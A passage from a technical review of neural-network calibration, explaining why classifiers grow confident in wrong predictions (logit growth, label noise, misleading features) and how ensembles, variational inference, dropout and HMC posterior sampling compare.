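|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 1.41 |
| (6, 3, 0) | 0.95, 0.05, 0.002 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 3.05 |

As in the earlier example of doubled logits, scaling up the logits raises the confidence without changing the predicted class. This lowers the loss if the prediction is right and raises it if the prediction is wrong. Once a network classifies all its training examples correctly, larger logits lower the loss on all of them. The test set still contains errors, and larger logits raise the loss on those.

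Suppose that a network gives every image the logits 2, 1 and 0 in some order, and that the second-ranked class is the right one for 5% of the images. Multiplying the logits by about 3 then gives the lowest average loss, with a confidence of 0.95 that matches the accuracy. If the top-ranked class is always right, as on a training set that the network has fitted completely, a larger multiplier always gives a lower loss. Training therefore pushes the confidence towards 100%, the accuracy on the training set, even though the accuracy on new images is lower.

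### Weight growth on separable data

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that this growth never ends for a linear classifier on separable data, where some linear boundary puts every training example on its correct side. With two classes, the weights after $t$ steps of gradient descent are

$$w(t) = \hat{w}\,\ln t + \rho(t)$$

Here $\hat{w}$ is a fixed vector that defines the boundary with the widest margin, and $\rho(t)$ is a remainder that grows much more slowly, if at all. The predicted class depends only on the direction of $w$, which converges, but the confidence also depends on the length of $w$, which keeps growing.

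A model with a single weight shows where the logarithm comes from. If the loss is $e^{-w}$, gradient descent increases $w$ at the rate $e^{-w}$, and the solution is $w = \ln t$ plus a correction that vanishes over time. Each step is smaller than the one before, but $w$ still grows without bound.

The training loss falls roughly as $1/t$. If the widest-margin boundary misclassifies even one validation example, however, the logistic loss on that example grows in proportion to $\ln t$, and so eventually does the loss on the whole validation set. Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 without regularisation, and the same pattern appeared:

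| Epoch | 50 | 200 | 400 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm (length) of the last layer's weights | 13.6 | 19.6 | 20.3 | 25.9 | 27.5 |
| Training error | 4% | 0.6% | 0.07% | 0% | 0% |
| Validation loss | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 1.01 | 1.18 |
| Validation error | 12.4% | 11.1% | 9.1% | 8.9% | 8.9% |

The norm divided by the logarithm of the epoch stays between 3.3 and 3.7 across all columns, which fits the theorem even though the network is not linear. The validation loss more than doubled while the validation error fell by over a quarter. If the correct predictions contributed almost nothing to the loss at epoch 4,000, the average loss per error was about 13, which corresponds to a probability of roughly two in a million for the true class.

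Soudry and colleagues advise watching the validation error, not the validation loss, when deciding when to stop training. This is good advice for someone who needs only the predicted class, but the rising loss is a useful warning for someone who also relies on the network's confidence.

*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2019) extends the theory to deep networks whose output scales as a fixed power of their weights, such as ReLU networks without bias terms. Many practical networks fall outside this class, and most train with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. With weight decay, the weights stop growing when the penalty balances the remaining loss, so a stronger penalty leaves smaller logits.

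*No Free Efficiency* (2026) points out that growing margins worsen calibration when confidence rises without a matching rise in accuracy. But an underconfident network can become better calibrated as its logits grow.

### The ResNet-50 experiment on CIFAR-10

In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs, using stochastic gradient descent with batches of 128 images and a momentum of 0.9. The learning rate was 0.1 for the first 150 epochs, 0.01 for the next 100 and 0.001 for the last 100. At each epoch they measured the average loss and entropy separately for correctly and incorrectly classified images.

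The average test loss rose markedly after epoch 150, when the learning rate first dropped. The loss on correctly classified test images kept falling, so the whole increase came from the misclassified ones. The calibration error on the test set also rose after epoch 150. The entropy of both correct and wrong test predictions fell throughout training, which means that the network became more confident in its errors as well as its correct answers.

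The set of errors changes during training, as it does between methods. If later training corrects the borderline errors, the remaining ones will have a higher average loss even if none of them has become more confident. This cannot explain the rise in loss over the whole test set, because that average always covers the same images. It could contribute to the fall in the errors' entropy, however, so tracking a fixed set of images would give a cleaner measurement.

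Mukhoti and colleagues sorted the training images into 25 bins by confidence and found that training gradually moved all of them into the top bin, above 0.96. Images were still moving into that bin at epoch 350, even though the network had reached 100% training accuracy by epoch 300.

### Testing the explanation with focal loss

If continued pressure on examples that are already correct causes the overconfidence, reducing that pressure should help. Mukhoti and colleagues tested this with focal loss, which multiplies the cross-entropy by a factor that shrinks as the labelled class becomes more probable:

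$$L_f = -(1 - p_y)^{\gamma}\,\ln p_y$$

With $\gamma = 0$ this is ordinary cross-entropy. For larger $\gamma$, the gradient at the last layer equals the cross-entropy gradient times

$$g(p_y, \gamma) = (1-p_y)^{\gamma} - \gamma\,p_y\,(1-p_y)^{\gamma-1}\ln p_y$$

With $\gamma = 3$, the factor $g$ is 1.29 at $p_y = 0.1$, 0.38 at 0.5 and 0.004 at 0.9. Focal loss therefore has a larger gradient than cross-entropy on badly classified examples and almost none on confidently correct ones. With one-hot labels its minimum is still at $p_y = 1$, so it slows the growth of the logits, but increasing them can still lower the loss.

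The team trained four ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10, one with cross-entropy and three with focal loss at $\gamma$ values of 1, 2 and 3. The norm of the last layer's weights was at first smaller in the cross-entropy network than in the others, but the order reversed between epochs 150 and 250, around when the networks began to lose calibration. After epoch 150, the loss on misclassified test images rose much less with focal loss than with cross-entropy. The focal-loss networks' predictions on those images also had higher entropy throughout, though the team called the difference marginal.

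The effect on the expected calibration error (ECE) was much larger, with one exception:

| Task and network | ECE, cross-entropy (%) | ECE, focal loss, $\gamma = 3$ (%) | Test error, cross-entropy (%) | Test error, focal loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 4.35 | 1.48 | 4.95 | 5.25 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 17.52 | 5.13 | 23.30 | 22.75 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 15.32 | 1.87 | 49.81 | 49.69 |
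| News articles, convolutional network | 17.92 | 8.67 | 26.68 | 29.26 |
| Film-review sentences, Tree-LSTM | 7.37 | 16.05 | 12.85 | 12.19 |

The cross-entropy network on CIFAR-10 had an accuracy of 0.9505. If it was overconfident at every level of confidence, its mean confidence was 0.994. By the inequality given earlier for mean confidence and accuracy, its errors then had a mean confidence of at least 0.88.

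Focal loss lowered the mean confidence over all test images by at least 3 percentage points. If the roughly 500 errors had accounted for the whole reduction, their confidence would have fallen by about 0.6 on average and their entropy would have risen substantially, but it rose only marginally. Most of the reduction must therefore have come from the 9,500 correct predictions. Focal loss improved calibration, but this does not show that it made errors much easier to spot.

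The experiment supports the explanation but doesn't isolate weight growth, because focal loss changes both the size of the weights and which examples drive the training. Temperature scaling provides separate evidence. Dividing the cross-entropy network's logits by 2.5 cut its calibration error from 4.35% to 1.35%. Using one number for the whole network removed most of the miscalibration, which suggests that the logits were mainly too large.

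Mukhoti and colleagues also trained a two-weight logistic regression on artificial data with 10% of the labels flipped. Cross-entropy and focal loss produced the same decision regions, but cross-entropy produced much larger weights, and its confidence on misclassified test points was almost always above 90%. The flipped labels make the data non-separable, so the cross-entropy weights have a finite optimum and the theorem that weights grow without limit does not apply. If the test labels were flipped at the same rate, about one label in ten is unpredictable, and the right confidence far from the boundary is about 90%. The example therefore shows that the choice of loss affects how confident the model is, but not that training inflated its confidence without limit.

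Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues proved in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* (2020) that the minimum of focal loss does not generally lie at the true class probabilities. For any $\gamma$ above 0, the optimal classifier is underconfident whenever its top probability is between 0.5 and 1. In a two-class problem where the true probability is 0.9, for example, focal loss with $\gamma = 3$ is lowest at a predicted probability of about 0.65. Charoenphakdee and colleagues suggest that focal loss calibrates deep networks in practice because its underconfidence offsets their overconfidence. The two biases need not cancel, which may explain why the focal-loss network was underconfident on film-review sentences, where its best temperature was 0.5.

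### The 2017 findings on network size and their revision

The link between overconfidence and training loss goes back to *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), which compared a small LeNet with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. The LeNet's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was far above its accuracy.

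Guo and colleagues then varied one design choice at a time. Calibration error grew substantially as they made ResNets deeper or wider. Batch normalisation, which rescales the activations inside a network, slightly improved the accuracy of a six-layer network but worsened its calibration. Strengthening weight decay kept improving calibration well past the setting that gave the best accuracy. During one stretch of training, a 110-layer ResNet's test error fell from 29% to 27% while its test loss rose. They concluded that the network had gained accuracy by giving up good probabilities, but did not claim to have established what caused the miscalibration.

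Larger and more accurate networks are not always more overconfident, although many readers drew that conclusion from earlier findings. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) found no such general trend among 180 image classifiers from 16 families. Larger networks within a family tended to have a higher calibration error, but some of the most accurate families, including vision transformers, were also among the best calibrated. Galil and colleagues found that the correlation between size and calibration error is positive for some architectures and negative for others.

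The amount of pretraining data did not explain the differences between families. For one ResNet-type model, the calibration error after temperature scaling was 0.0185 with both 1.3 million and 300 million pretraining images. Longer pretraining made the models more accurate but worse calibrated, which fits the account of growing logits. Minderer and colleagues suspect that architecture is the main reason for the remaining variation.

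*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that three newer models, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, were instead systematically underconfident on ImageNet. ConvNeXt was more accurate than an older vision transformer (86.2% against 81.8%) but had a higher calibration error (0.094 against 0.038). The calibration ranking did not carry over to four sets of medical images, where convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers among both older and newer models.

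These models differ in too many ways to credit any single ingredient, but label smoothing shows how a training recipe can stop the logits from growing. Label smoothing moves a small part of the target probability to the other classes. With ten classes and 5% smoothing, the target is 0.95 for the labelled class and 0.0056 for each of the others. The loss is lowest when the labelled class's logit is 5.1 above the rest, and rises if the gap widens.

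Calibration error alone does not show whether a network is overconfident or underconfident. In Mukhoti and colleagues' results for Tiny-ImageNet, a network trained with label smoothing had a calibration error of 15.23%, almost the same as the 15.32% for plain cross-entropy. But the best temperature was 0.7 for the label-smoothing network, which means it was underconfident, and 1.4 for the cross-entropy network, which means it was overconfident.

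### Wrong labels in the training data

Unlike scaling the logits, label noise in the training set can change the predicted class. If 9% of training labels are wrong at random, a network that could not memorise individual images would do best with a confidence of about 0.91 on clear images. But a network with enough capacity can assign a probability near 1 to every training label, including the wrong ones. A test image that closely resembles a mislabelled training image may then receive the same wrong label with high confidence.

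*Do Not Imitate, Reinforce* (2026) measured how wrong labels affect calibration on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-10N, a version labelled by human annotators. About 9% of the labels are wrong in one CIFAR-10N set and about 40% in another. With standard cross-entropy training, confidence levelled off at a high value within tens of epochs, and calibration error grew with the share of wrong labels. The paper's method, which refines its predictions in several steps, ended with lower confidence when more labels were wrong.

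Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, analyze the combined effect of noise and growing weights mathematically. They studied two-class problems where the labels have a constant amount of randomness and the data have at least as many effective dimensions as there are training examples. No classifier can predict such labels perfectly on new data, but the training set is still separable. If gradient descent is run to convergence, the test loss is therefore unbounded and the calibration error does not vanish.

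If gradient descent stops at the right time, its predicted probabilities approach the true ones as the training set grows. For a broad class of these problems, it also needs only polynomially many examples to classify well, while any classifier that fits every training label needs exponentially many. Memorising noise can therefore harm accuracy as well as calibration. The ideal stopping time in the proof depends on the true weights, which are unknown in practice, so an engineer has to estimate it from validation data.

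### Features that point to the wrong class

Some errors come from the features that the last layer receives, and rescaling the logits cannot fix them. For example, if a two-class network's logits differ by 3 on a correct prediction and by 6 on an error, its confidences are 0.953 and 0.998. Dividing all logits by 3 lowers these to 0.73 and 0.88, but the error still has the higher confidence, so any threshold that rejects the error also rejects the correct prediction.

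*Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* reports that convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet can make high-confidence decisions from patterns that look meaningless to people. One reason networks rely on these patterns is that they help on ordinary test images, where they occur with the right class. When a pattern occurs with a different class, it gives the network strong evidence for a wrong answer.

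*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) tested whether confident errors can be detected by checking if a prediction stays the same under six mild changes to the image: rotation, brightness, noise, contrast, blur and JPEG compression. Models trained on a retinal imaging task made many wrong predictions that survived these changes. In every model family, the combined consistency score was on average worse than plain confidence at detecting errors on unmodified images. Among high-confidence predictions, the share of changes that left the predicted label unchanged was barely better than chance at detecting errors.

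### Errors that survive retraining

Retraining a network shows which of its errors recur and which depend on chance. Chance affects many individual predictions. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) compared pairs of models on nine chemistry datasets, with each model trained on its own random resample of the training data. On average, the two models' accuracies differed by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points, but the models disagreed on 8% to 22% of the test predictions.

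Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 1,500 classifiers on five kinds of medical image, 50 for each combination of dataset and architecture. The 50 models did not all agree on 1.2% of images for blood cells with ConvNeXt, and on 50% for breast ultrasound with an EfficientNet, with the other combinations in between. On some other images, every model predicted the same wrong class. Neither comparing retrained models nor averaging sampled networks can reveal errors that all the networks share.

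Larger networks reduced the problem when they were also more accurate. Replacing a small EfficientNet with a larger one raised accuracy on retinal scans from 86.7% to 91.1% and reduced the share of errors common to all the models. On chest X-rays, accuracy and the overall stability of the predictions hardly changed.

These results have two limits as evidence about confident errors. The 50 models started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the random initialization of the last layer, so they probably shared more errors than fully independent networks would. Lockfisch and colleagues also measured how stable the predicted class was, not how confident the models were in it, so all 50 models could make the same error with a confidence of only 0.55 each.

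*What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) reports that a model is more likely to keep a wrong answer after the image is changed if many other models gave the same answer. Under one group of image changes, models kept their wrong answer 61% of the time when at least 75% of the other models shared it, and 27% of the time when at most 25% did. Under a second group, the figures were 19% and 6%. The comparison does not control for the models' original confidence, and some of the shared answers may be right and the labels wrong.

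### What to plot for a trained network

A tester who has saved copies of the network from different epochs can compare their loss on held-out data, computed separately for correct and wrong predictions. If the loss on errors rises while the error rate stays flat or falls, growing logits are the likely cause. For a fair comparison, the tester should also track a fixed set of images, such as those the final network gets wrong. The same plot should include the average difference between the two largest logits. This difference is more informative than the norm of the last layer's weights, because the features feeding that layer can also grow.

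*Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) refits a temperature after every epoch to split the validation loss into a part that recalibration can remove and a part that remains. The two parts generally reach their minimum at different epochs. If the fitted temperature rises while the loss after rescaling stays flat, only the scale of the logits has got worse. If the rescaled loss rises too, the predictions themselves are losing information, as they would if the network were memorising wrong labels.

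A scatter plot of the top probability against the true-class probability shows individual errors. Correct predictions lie on the diagonal, and confident errors lie in the corner where the top probability is near 1 and the true-class probability is near 0. *CNN-Based Retinal OCT Classification* (2026) plotted predictions for retinal scans this way and found errors with a top probability between about 0.5 and 0.8 in the training, validation and test sets. The pattern hardly changed between sets, so it gave no strong evidence that late overfitting alone was responsible. Comparing the plots before and after temperature scaling is useful for seeing which errors remain more confident than most correct predictions.

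| Plot | Growing logits | Memorised wrong labels | Misleading features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out loss by epoch, split by correctness | Loss on errors rises, error rate flat or falling | Loss on errors and error rate both rise late in training | Loss on some errors is high from early on |
| Fitted temperature and rescaled loss | Temperature rises, rescaled loss stays flat | Rescaled loss also rises | Rescaling leaves the same errors among the most confident predictions |
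| Confidence in a sample of wrong training labels | No specific pattern | Approaches 1 | No specific pattern |
| Number of retrained networks with the same error, against mean confidence | Errors vary, confidence is high in general | Errors fade after relabelling | Same wrong class with high confidence each time |

The third plot requires checking a random sample of training labels by hand. For a confident test error, it also helps to look at the training images with the most similar features, since a mislabelled one would suggest memorisation. Most networks will show a mixture of patterns, because growing logits also raise the confidence of errors caused by bad features or wrong labels.

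For the last plot, five retrained networks are enough for a first look, preferably with different random starting weights in all layers. The tester should match images by file name, not by their position in the output. An earlier version of *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (2026) matched by position when comparing how readily networks forget individual training images. This gave correlations between training runs of 0.002 to 0.137, which made forgetting look random. The corrected version matched the same runs by file path and found correlations of 0.35 to 0.53.

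## Why approximate Bayesian networks stay confident in some errors

An approximate Bayesian network can be very confident in an error only if nearly all of its sampled networks are confident in the same error. The samples learn from the same images with the same loss, so they can share the faults of a standard network. The usual approximations may also draw samples that are more alike than exact sampling would. Better sampling would help only if samples from the exact posterior would agree less on these errors.

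### What averaging can change

Suppose five sampled networks classify an image in a two-class problem. The table shows the probability each network assigns to the wrong class, with entropies in nats.

| Probabilities of the wrong class | Average | Predictive entropy | Average entropy of the samples | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.90, 0.97, 0.92, 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.006 |
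| 0.95, 0.90, 0.20, 0.92, 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

In the first row all five networks make the error, and the average is as confident as a typical member. In the second row two networks favour the right class, which lowers the confidence to 0.65. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, derive an approximation for large training sets that links mutual information to the spread of the probabilities. For two classes with average probability $\bar p$ it is

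$$\mathrm{MI} \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{2\,\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}$$

This gives 0.006 for the first row and 0.24 for the second, close to the exact values.

If a third network also disagreed, giving the wrong class 0.10 instead of 0.90, the average would be 0.49 and the error would disappear. Averaging therefore corrects many of the errors on which the samples disagree most, so the errors that remain are mostly those on which they agree.

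Averaging also lowers the confidence of correct predictions. If the class in the table were correct, the same two disagreeing networks would still lower its confidence from 0.94 to 0.65. Averaging makes errors easier to find only if the sampled networks disagree more on errors than on correct predictions.

Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, trained ensembles of ten ResNet-18 networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 of different sizes. With large training sets, mutual information, which measures disagreement between the networks, was clearly higher on misclassified test images than on correctly classified ones. With few training images, it was similar for both groups and so did not help to find errors. Below about 1,000 images, mutual information rose as the training set grew, although more data should reduce it.

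### Variational fits that are too narrow

With $\beta = 1$, the mean-field objective $F(q)$ given earlier is, up to a constant, the KL divergence from the fitted distribution $q$ to the posterior:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w \mid D)\big) = \int q(w)\,\ln\frac{q(w)}{p(w \mid D)}\,dw$$

The integral weights each setting of the network's parameters by $q(w)$. If $q$ gives probability to settings that fit the data badly, the ratio there is very large and so is the penalty. Settings that fit well but have almost no probability under $q$ contribute almost nothing, so the divergence can miss important parts of the posterior, as Balabanov, Mehlig and Linander (2022) note in *Bayesian posterior approximation with stochastic ensembles*. The objective therefore penalizes a fit that is too wide much more than one that is too narrow.

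A mean-field approximation can underestimate the variance of a network's output, as an example with two weights shows. Suppose the posterior over the weights is Gaussian, each weight has a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. A mean-field Gaussian cannot represent the correlation, and the best fit gives each weight a variance of $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$. If a two-class network's logit is the sum of the two weights, its variance is 3.8 under the posterior but only 0.38 under the fit.

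A standard approximation converts this into confidence. For a Gaussian logit with mean $m$ and variance $v$, the averaged confidence is about

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{|m|}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v/8}}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

With $m = 3$, the confidence is 0.87 under the posterior, 0.94 under the mean-field fit and 0.95 for a single network with the mean weights. The fit therefore loses most of the reduction in confidence that comes from averaging. If the logit were the difference between the two weights, its variance would be 0.2 under the posterior and 0.38 under the fit. The fit would then overestimate the variance, so narrow weight distributions do not make every prediction overconfident.

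The objective also barely improves when $q$ covers several regions of good fit instead of one. If the posterior has $K$ equally probable, well-separated regions and $q$ matches one of them exactly, the divergence is only $\ln K$, or 2.3 nats for ten regions. Balabanov and colleagues derive the same term for ensembles, where using $K$ networks instead of one lowers the objective by $\ln K$. This is tiny compared with the terms summed over all the weights.

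Izmailov and colleagues sampled the weights of a CIFAR-10 network with HMC and found that most had a standard deviation close to that of the prior, about 0.45. They started their mean-field fit at the weights of a trained network, with a standard deviation of 0.1 per weight. The fitted network made more confident predictions than HMC. This agrees with the retinal benchmark described earlier, where the mean-field network made many errors with almost no uncertainty.

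### Dropout noise set by a fixed rate

In Monte Carlo dropout, the spread of the samples depends on the drop rate, which the designer usually chooses by hand. Copying every training image ten times would make the exact posterior much narrower but leave the distribution of the random masks unchanged.

Dropout noise also averages out when many units support the same answer. Suppose a two-class network's logit for the wrong class is 6, the sum of $n$ equal contributions from units in the last hidden layer. Dropout with rate $r$ removes each contribution with probability $r$ and scales up the rest to keep the mean at 6. The variance of the logit is then $\frac{r}{1-r}\cdot\frac{36}{n}$. With a rate of 0.5 and ten units, the variance is 3.6 and the confidence falls from 0.998 to 0.98. With 100 units, the variance is 0.36 and the confidence only falls to 0.996. With a rate of 0.1, the confidence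 is 0.996 even with ten units. Dropout therefore does little to lower confidence in an error that many units support, which may partly explain why it raised Tsiligkaridis's median entropies only modestly.

Dropout can come close to the posterior if its rate is tuned to do so. Balabanov and colleagues trained 50 dropout networks from different starting weights and combined one random pass from each. They chose the drop rate to match published HMC results, not to maximise accuracy. The combined predictions were closer to HMC than those of an ordinary ensemble, and matched HMC's predicted class on 94.1% of CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 92.5% for the ordinary ensemble. But most users have no HMC run to tune against, and this result comes from combining dropout with an ensemble, so it does not apply to a single dropout network.

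### Samples from one region, with shared data

Monte Carlo dropout, the Laplace approximation and mean-field variational inference all draw their samples around one trained solution, unlike ensembles. A single connected region of weight space can contain networks that disagree, but a narrow Gaussian around one point in it misses most of them. In HMC experiments, Izmailov and colleagues found that one long chain, which is very unlikely to jump between isolated regions, produced nearly as much variety in its predictions as several independent chains. With the computing budget held fixed, two or three chains were only slightly better than one.

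Ensemble members share their training data, architecture and labels. Jain and Bates measured how much disagreement an ensemble misses because its members share the data. They created many randomly reweighted versions of each training set, trained an ensemble on each version, and split the mutual information into two parts:

$$\mathrm{MI}_{\text{total}} = \mathrm{MI}_{\text{data}} + \mathrm{MI}_{\text{seeds}}$$

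The data part measures how much the ensembles' average predictions differ between versions of the training data. The seeds part measures how much members trained on the same version disagree because of their random starting weights and data order. The seeds part was usually larger, so an ordinary ensemble, whose members all train on the same data, usually captures most of the total disagreement.

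The method can still miss some sources of error. All the reweighted versions contain the same images and labels, so if the original set often shows one class against a particular background, or gives one kind of image the wrong label, every version does too. The mathematical result behind the method also assumes that some setting of the network's weights reproduces the true probabilities exactly. Errors caused by a missing feature or a biased label can persist however many networks one trains, like the errors shared by all 50 of Lockfisch and colleagues' retrained models.

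### Sampling the posterior almost exactly

Izmailov and colleagues sampled the posterior of a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with full-batch HMC to separate the faults of the approximations from those of Bayesian inference itself. They used 40,960 of the 50,000 training images and left out data augmentation, because training on randomly altered copies of images has no clear interpretation as a likelihood. They also replaced batch normalisation, which makes the output for one image depend on the others in its batch.

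The prior was a Gaussian with variance 0.2. Each HMC proposal required 70,248 small steps. The team ran three chains, discarded the first 50 samples of each and kept the next 240, which gave 720 networks. The whole run took more computation than 60 million epochs of standard training.

No diagnostic can prove that such a sampler has reached the posterior. The team compared the variation within chains to the variation between them, and by this measure the chains agreed closely for about 91% of the predicted test probabilities. They did not agree on some individual weights, so the samples describe the predictions more reliably than they describe the weights.

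The next table compares other methods with HMC. Agreement is the share of test images on which a method predicts the same class as HMC. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the method's and HMC's class probabilities, averaged over test images, so 0 means identical probabilities. The HMC row compares one chain with the other two.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Agreement with HMC (%) | Total variation from HMC | Accuracy on corrupted images (%) |
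|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC, one chain | 89.64 | 94.01 | 0.074 | 70.91 |
| Standard network | 83.44 | 85.48 | 0.190 | 71.04 |
| Ensemble of 50 | 88.49 | 91.52 | 0.115 | 76.99 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.45 | 88.75 | 0.136 | 75.40 |
| Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics | 89.32 | 91.54 | 0.110 | 78.80 |

HMC had the highest accuracy on ordinary test images and the best likelihood. However, the comparison used one small architecture without data augmentation, and the standard network's accuracy of 83% is low for CIFAR-10. The size of HMC's advantage could differ for networks trained the usual way.

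### Where the near-exact posterior is overconfident or underconfident

On ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, the averaged HMC prediction was underconfident, whereas the standard network was very overconfident. HMC also had higher predictive entropies than the standard network, the ensemble or the mean-field fit.

Balabanov and colleagues recomputed the scores from the published chains, combining all three, and trained their own ensembles for comparison. Loss is the average negative log-likelihood in nats, and ECE is the expected calibration error.

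| Method | Accuracy (%) | Loss | ECE | Accuracy, corrupted (%) | Loss, corrupted | ECE, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC, three chains | 90.68 | 0.307 | 0.059 | 71.05 | 0.879 | 0.079 |
| Ensemble of 50 | 88.82 | 0.339 | 0.028 | 78.48 | 0.647 | 0.042 |
| 50 dropout networks, one pass each | 90.82 | 0.301 | 0.057 | 76.32 | 0.713 | 0.064 |

If HMC was underconfident at every level of confidence, its mean confidence was about 0.848. A calibrated model with that confidence would make about 1,520 errors on 10,000 images, but HMC made 932. This kind of test is usually used to detect the opposite fault, where a model makes more errors than a calibrated one would.

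However, the individual HMC samples were often overconfident. For some test images, the probability of the right class jumped between nearly 1 and nearly 0 from one sample to the next. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that a wide prior over the weights favours networks with very confident predictions. The training labels cannot correct this, because the network is flexible enough to fit them all with high confidence. The average over samples can still be well calibrated if the overconfident samples predict different classes for the same image.

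This explanation implies that even near-exact sampling will leave confident errors on images where the sampled networks all make the same mistake. The published entropy histograms combine correct and wrong predictions, so it is unclear how many such errors HMC made.

The ensemble and the mean-field fit were better calibrated than HMC, perhaps because they were more confident. A distribution narrower than the posterior can match the actual frequency of errors better if the posterior is too wide. Good calibration is therefore not evidence that an approximation is close to the posterior, or vice versa.

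### Corrupted images

HMC lost its advantage on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the test set with 16 kinds of corruption, such as noise, at five levels of severity. Its average accuracy was about 71%, no better than a single standard network's and well below the ensemble's. At high severity, the single network beat it.

HMC's calibration error rose to 0.079. This measure doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so the rise could come from overconfidence on badly corrupted images, underconfidence on mildly corrupted ones, or both. HMC's loss was higher than the ensemble's, at 0.879, which means it gave the right class less probability on average, but part of that difference reflects its lower accuracy.

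Izmailov and colleagues compared individual small fully connected networks on MNIST test images with added random noise. At one strong noise level, a standard network classified nearly 60% of the images correctly, while a single HMC sample classified about 20% correctly. They think the networks HMC samples have a higher training loss than networks trained the standard way. Averaging the samples makes up for this on clean images but not on noisy ones.

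Approximations that were closer to HMC also tended to be less robust. Among the stochastic-gradient samplers, a version with momentum and a repeating learning-rate cycle came closer to HMC than plain Langevin dynamics did (total variation of 0.099 against 0.110). But it was less accurate on corrupted images (76.4% against 78.8%). Izmailov and colleagues point out that good results on corrupted images may therefore be a sign of a poor approximation. This weakens one common argument for Bayesian methods, although the evidence covers only small networks.

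### Tempering and the softmax likelihood

One way to adjust the width of a posterior is to raise it to a power:

$$p_T(w \mid D) \propto \big(p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\big)^{1/T}$$

Setting $T = 1$ gives the ordinary posterior. A lower temperature gives a narrower, "cold" posterior, and a higher one gives a wider, "warm" posterior. With a Gaussian prior, setting $T = 0.1$ is equivalent to counting every training label ten times and dividing the prior variance by ten. Temperature scaling uses a different temperature, which divides the logits after training.

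In 2020, Wenzel and colleagues reported that Bayesian networks at $T = 1$ did worse than a single standard network and needed a cold posterior to perform well. Izmailov and colleagues reran the CIFAR-10 experiment with Wenzel and colleagues' code and traced the effect to data augmentation:

| Setting | Accuracy at $T=1$ (%) | Accuracy at $T=0.1$ (%) | Loss at $T=1$ | Loss at $T=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
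| Batch normalisation, augmentation | 87.46 | 91.12 | 0.376 | 0.282 |
| Batch normalisation, no augmentation | 86.93 | 85.20 | 0.401 | 0.479 |
| Replacement normalisation, augmentation | 85.47 | 89.63 | 0.434 | 0.317 |
| Replacement normalisation, no augmentation | 84.27 | 80.84 | 0.471 | 0.574 |

Cooling the posterior improved results when the training data were augmented and worsened them otherwise, whichever normalisation the network used. On IMDB film reviews, where the team used their own HMC sampler, $T = 1$ gave the best accuracy and likelihood of the temperatures they tried. Colder posteriors improved only the calibration error, and only slightly.

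The softmax likelihood may explain this result. It multiplies the probabilities that a network gives to the training labels, as if each label were one independent draw from the predicted distribution. With augmentation, the network sees many altered copies of each image. Together, these copies carry more information than one image but less than the same number of new images. The ordinary likelihood doesn't account for this, so the posterior is wider than it should be.

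Aitchison argued in 2020 that benchmark labels cause a similar mismatch. If a dataset includes an image only when $S$ people independently agree on its label, the label is more reliable than a single draw, and the correct likelihood is $p_y^S$ instead of $p_y$. This has the same effect as tempering the likelihood with $T = 1/S$. This account would fit HMC's underconfidence on clean CIFAR-10 images. However, cooling to $T = 0.1$ hurt without augmentation, so reliable labels cannot justify that much cooling.

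Systematic errors in training labels can make an approximate Bayesian network more confident in its mistakes. If annotators consistently mistake one species for another, the likelihood counts each wrong label as evidence for the wrong species. More of these labels make the posterior favor that species more strongly, and the posterior samples agree more closely.

Millard, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Humble your Overconfident Networks*, temper only the likelihood and set $T$ to the training set size. They call the result a cold posterior, but it gives the data less influence, so it is warm in the sense used here. They report better calibration than standard training. This posterior barely favors good networks over bad ones. With ten classes, a network that fits every label perfectly has a tempered likelihood of 1, while one that gives every class equal probability has 0.1. An exact sampler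 would therefore return mostly networks that resemble random draws from the prior. The good results probably depend on the method's gradient steps and, on CIFAR, on starting from trained networks, so they are weak evidence about which posterior is best.

### Whether exact Bayesian predictions can be confident

Fisher and Marzouk (2025), in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, avoid sampling error by choosing a prior that makes exact inference possible. They allow the inner weights $\Theta$ of a network to take only a finite list of values $\Theta^{(1)}, \dots, \Theta^{(J)}$, with up to 200,000 entries, and use an ordinary Gaussian prior for the last layer. The prediction $\tilde y$ for a new input is then an exact weighted average:

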